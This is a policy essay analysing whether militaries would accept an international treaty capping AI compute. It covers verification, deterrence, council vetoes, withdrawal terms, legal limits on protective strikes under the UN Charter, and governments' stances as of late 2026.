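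Armed forces have shared sensitive data before. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged almost all the telemetry from their missile tests, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But each side received the same kind of information it gave. A state asked to open its bases to two powers without inspecting theirs has a much weaker reason to agree.

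### A frozen lead or a frozen lag

American generals could say that a cap gives away their advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, which they estimate at about six months over the nearest Chinese company. If AI speeds up its own development, a country might turn even a six-month lead into a large military advantage. Countries further behind have the opposite complaint, that a cap would hold them in place while the leaders kept the large models they had already trained.

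The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had the same difficulty. It limited the capital ship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3. This halted an expensive naval race for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented their country's lower limit. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and its obligations ended at the end of 1936.

Scher and colleagues answer the country leading in AI by arguing that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so building it first would be a disaster. This convinces only governments that share their view of the danger, and it has little bearing on the military value of ordinary models. Scher and colleagues also offer AI infrastructure for permitted uses to countries that are behind.

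Negotiators could offer members with few AI chips a gradually increasing share of new ones. Article VI lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production, and the treaty could also specify how to divide it. But the leading armies' advantage would then shrink every year, which they may like even less than a freeze. Drafters can choose how quickly the gap closes, but no rate will satisfy both sides.

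### What it takes to deter a cheat

Every defence ministry can say that it would obey the limits but its rivals would not. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff into the early 1990s. Western governments learned its scale only from defectors. The convention had no inspections, so this is stronger evidence against unverified promises than against verified ones.

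North Korea signed the NPT and still built a bomb. Critics of an AI treaty cite this as proof that treaties restrain only states with little wish to cheat. Defenders answer that North Korea first tested a bomb 21 years after signing. Both readings are fair, but a 21-year delay would be very valuable in AI.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides really differ. Let G be what a government expects to gain from a secret project that succeeds, L what it expects to lose if others stop it, and d the chance that they do. Cheating looks worthwhile if

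(1 − d) × G > d × L,

so deterrence requires

d > G / (G + L).

If a government thinks the gain from a successful secret project equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the project in time to deter it from cheating. If it thinks the gain is nine times the loss, they need a chance above 90 percent, which they cannot promise when searching for small hidden sites. But if it believes that success would kill its own people, the gain is negative and it has no reason to cheat, even without inspections.

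*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that leaders who understood the danger would have little reason to break a treaty, because "They don't want to die either." A leader who didn't understand it would still face an alliance of world powers that did. Critics reply that governments act on the payoffs they perceive. American and Soviet leaders both expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas many people today expect the first country with superintelligence to win outright.

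The alliance is a convincing answer to a small or medium-sized state that defects, but much less so if the defector is one of the alliance's leaders. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and invaded anyway, and other nuclear powers sent Ukraine weapons and money but did not join the fighting. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had thorough inspections, but it still ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

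Some critics say that a flawed treaty is worse than none, because it stops careful developers while ruthless governments continue in secret. The strength of this objection depends on how much a secret project can achieve. A hidden site too small for satellites to find would need years to match a very large training run, so honest states would have time to respond. Better algorithms would shorten that time and make the critics' case much stronger.

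### Constitutions and secrecy laws

An official who shows classified records to a foreign inspector may be committing a crime. In some countries the constitution also protects private contractors from searches without a warrant, and a government can't remove that protection by signing a treaty.

Most of these obstacles are ordinary laws, which a legislature can change. Scher and colleagues note that the United States passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and amended its Clean Air Act after joining the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. They suggest that the American government could centralise private chips under its power to take property for public use if it paid compensation. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a state hosting a challenge inspection to take account of its constitutional duties on property and searches when it arranges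 access.

The American statute of 1998 is also a warning, because it allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives no state such a right. Congress thereby restored for the United States much of the military exemption that the negotiators had kept out of the convention.

An AI treaty could guard against states using domestic law to block inspections by taking effect for a state only after the other parties had seen its implementing law. That law would have to let inspectors into classified sites, set a short deadline for any warrant and contain no national-security override. A later legislature could still add an override, so the treaty should let the other parties suspend the same access at their own sites until it is repealed.

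### A council of two

At first, the Executive Council has only two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and either country can veto the agency's decisions. Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic because no AI agreement would work without both countries. They also argue that a small council can change the rules quickly.

The vetoes resolve many of the sovereignty objections for the two members, but they also make the treaty hard to enforce against either country. The Council needs consensus to approve a challenge inspection, find a violation or order a remedy, and the draft has no rule excluding the accused member from the vote.

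Members outside the Council have much less protection. If the French army wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, it would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, while France would have no say over American or Chinese runs. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect for all members as soon as the Council agrees on them. France could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council could ignore France's views. Under the draft, however, only Council members pay for the regular budget.

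Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow, and they leave its membership to negotiation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the initial Council, and several would probably demand a seat with a veto. If each member independently blocked one proposal in ten, a council of two would adopt 81 percent of proposals, and a council of nine would adopt 39 percent.

Adding seats without vetoes would be better. The treaty could require a large majority, including both leading powers, to raise a training limit, and a simple majority, excluding the accused state, to find a violation. An amendment would bind only the states that had ratified it. The United States and China might refuse to give up their immunity, but they would then be asking other armies to accept a rule that nobody could enforce against their own.

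Access to chips is the main reason to join on such unequal terms. Under Article VI, members would by default refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also control sales to outsiders of other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or better, including those in modern phones. A country that imports its chips would find this hard to bear. But China is building its own supply chain, and any nuclear power could decide that an independent military programme is worth the restrictions. India, Pakistan and Israel made a similar choice when they stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons.

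### Would a nuclear-armed state accept Article XV?

A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines to places the Council approves, or permanently disable them. After withdrawing, it may still face the use of force if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond what they readily find in past treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year.

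A nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to agree to this. If the United States withdrew, it would have to surrender or destroy El Capitan, its nuclear-weapons computer. A country with a million H100-equivalents would give up about $31 billion of hardware, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, and lose the services its hospitals, banks and companies ran on it.

The clause also works badly in the case that matters most to a general. Suppose the United States discovers that China is secretly training models far above the compute limit, and China blocks any finding against itself. If the United States then withdraws, it must disable its own chips while China keeps the secret ones. Because the Council decides by consensus, China could also reject every proposed location for the American chips, leaving destruction as the only option.

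A government in that position would probably ignore the clause, and nobody could force a nuclear power to obey it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, put in place before a crisis. The two countries could install off-switches in each other's clusters, keep important hardware in third countries, or use chips that stop unless several governments renew their licences. These would be more reliable than a promise to dismantle, but a ministry would fear that its rival might use them to disable its computers at the start of a war.

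A more modest clause might attract more signatures:

> A Party that gives notice of withdrawal shall, for three years, keep its covered chip clusters under the agency's monitoring and remain within the training limits. During that time, other Parties shall not sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them. If an independent panel finds another Party in serious breach, a Party may suspend its own obligations in proportion to the breach without giving notice.

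The first paragraph lets a nuclear power keep its weapons computers. The third lets it respond to cheating without disarming first, much as general treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party. A state could still expel the inspectors halfway through the three years. Losing access to foreign chips would then hurt an importer within a few years, as its existing chips wore out, but would have little effect on a country with its own chip factories.

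### Protective actions and the UN Charter

International law has no police force, so the MIRI draft relies on its members for enforcement. Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" against members or non-members when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

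The article limits these actions. Outside emergencies, a state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, must not serve to seize territory or overthrow a government, and must end when the threat does. The state must also publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council reviews what it did. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider force anyway, and that saying so openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely.

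Whether this is lawful depends partly on the target. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments and lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The classic test, from an 1837 dispute over the steamship *Caroline*, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming", with no other means and no time to deliberate. A training run that might lead to superintelligence years later doesn't meet that test.

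The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before the reactor could start operating. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter, with the United States voting in favour. Scher and colleagues cite later cases, including the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states use force to stop weapons programmes, but they don't make such force legal.

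Article XII therefore appears incompatible with the Charter when used against a non-member without Security Council authorisation, because a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that never signed it. Its legality between members is less clear. A state can consent to foreign force on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can do so years in advance and whether it can later withdraw that consent. If Article XII and the Charter conflict, the Charter prevails.

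The draft's definitions make the problem worse. Article II presumes that an unauthorised run aims at superintelligence. If that presumption also applies to Article XII, an air force that secretly spent about a million dollars training a maintenance model could expose its data centre to a missile strike. The attacked state would also have promised not to retaliate against a strike that met Article XII's conditions. If the data centre held a nuclear-weapons computer, the state might think the strike was the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

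Force would often come too late anyway. Under Article XI, a state has five days to explain a suspicious activity, in which a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete more than 40 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The same cluster would need about 12 days to reach 10^26, so there is time to interrupt only much larger runs. A drafter could write:

> The presumption in Article II does not apply to the use of force. A Party may use armed force under this Agreement only where the Charter of the United Nations permits it, and never against a facility that supports the command or safety of nuclear weapons. Any Party may respond to a breach of the training limits by suspending sales of chips, cloud services and technical assistance.

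This approach gives up some deterrence, since any of the five permanent members can block action by the Security Council. A nuclear power might also be tempted to train its model inside a protected weapons laboratory, so such sites would need stricter monitoring in return. But the approach removes a provision that could by itself keep most armed forces from accepting the treaty.

### A shared power to stop

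Under a multi-sovereign design from 2026, an international organisation would bring most frontier computing into a few sites and develop advanced AI there. It could punish a violation by restricting a state's access, first to the best models and eventually to computing in general. Member states could also stop dangerous projects themselves. A minority, for example about 30 percent, could shut down computing remotely, and in extreme cases a capable state could attack a facility alone. The sites would be far from cities to limit casualties.

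This design lets a group of smaller states start action, whereas the MIRI draft usually lets either of two states block it. The United States and China therefore could not protect each other's projects by agreement. The organisation would also be easier to restrain, because members would have switches it didn't control.

But a low threshold makes abuse easier. If each state had one vote, the 27 members of the European Union could shut down computing on their own in an organisation of up to 90 members. A 30 percent minority might also vote to disable an army's computers because it opposed the army's war. A defence ministry that depended on those computers would therefore want its own supply or a veto, and either would undermine the design. Under the design, a central facility would also continue to develop advanced AI, which doesn't help if nobody can control the result.

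Negotiators could adopt only the minority vote. A third of the members might be able to pause a training run for 14 days while inspectors examined it, but not switch off finished models. An army could then keep using its existing systems during a conflict, and a hostile group of states could only delay its next system. The treaty would need to limit repeated votes on the same run.

### Starting with civilian systems

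The main alternative is to leave military programmes out at first. A 2023 plan by Robert Trager and others would certify states on how they regulate civilian AI. Certified states would refuse to trade AI chips, or products that rely on AI, with uncertified ones. Governments could agree to this without letting inspectors onto military bases, and inspectors could gain experience with companies, which own most frontier chips.

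The case for exempting military programmes is strong if the alternative is no agreement at all. But a government could then avoid regulation by moving a large training run into a military laboratory or giving a company a defence contract, and the most worrying runs might be the only unregulated ones. Exemptions also tend to last. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, partly because they were hard to detect, and governments took another 33 years to agree a treaty that banned them.

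Inspections under a treaty can start with civilian sites while its limits still apply to military ones. In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues describe a staged route, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China begin with joint promises and limited declarations, then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large training runs. Next they test methods for verifying how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect only after those tests.

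The appendix doesn't say when military sites would come under the jurisdiction. Its annual reports also include each system's purpose, which isn't needed to enforce a compute limit and which armies would be especially reluctant to disclose. The table shows one way to add military sites.

| Stage | Civilian sites | Defence sites | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Locations and chip counts | Encrypted list of sites, with only the total number of chips open | Totals agree with sellers' records |
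| Pilot verification | Monitoring equipment at a few company sites | The same equipment at an unclassified military computer, for example one used for weather forecasts | Each side's engineers have tried to cheat the equipment and failed |
| Defence sites | Full monitoring | One classified site in each country, then all of them by a fixed date | Inspectors can confirm compliance and the host finds no leak |

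The training limits would bind armed forces as soon as the treaty took effect, but inspections would start later. If the inspection equipment wasn't ready by a fixed date, the largest military clusters would have to power down or accept inspectors in person. Without this rule, a ministry could put off inspection forever by finding fault with each new device. A state could still finish a secret training run before the first inspector arrived.

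### Where governments stand in late 2026

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has made the proposal closest to a general agreement. On 30 November he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these subjects is specific to defence, so whether the compact covered military programmes would depend on its text. Britain had earlier declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, citing national security and concerns about global governance.

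President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg (2026) in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. That statement was about regulation in general, but the United States has also opposed talks specifically on military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in December 2025 four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Israel, North Korea and Russia) voted against a General Assembly resolution to hold three days of informal talks on the subject.

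China is more willing to talk about international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 emphasises cooperation between states and help for countries with less AI capacity. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Bruun and colleagues discuss both among efforts to govern civilian AI, so the plan and the proposal are weak evidence that China would open its military programmes. China neither opposed the talks on military AI nor abstained, but it did abstain on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons. In negotiations on those weapons, it joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the text cover only "lethal" systems, a word that most states thought might create a loophole.

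The United Nations handles civilian and military AI separately. Its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance may deal only with non-military uses. Military AI is covered by informal talks scheduled for Geneva in June 2026 and by a longer negotiation on autonomous weapons, whose mandate ends this year. Both address defence programmes, but mainly how armies use AI. When the Secretary-General asked for views on military AI, many states wanted rules based on "the application and use of AI, rather than on the technology itself", as Bruun and colleagues summarise the replies. A compute limit would instead regulate the technology. None of the 11 priorities that states listed for future talks is a limit on training, so a government that wants one would have to add it to the agenda or negotiate elsewhere.
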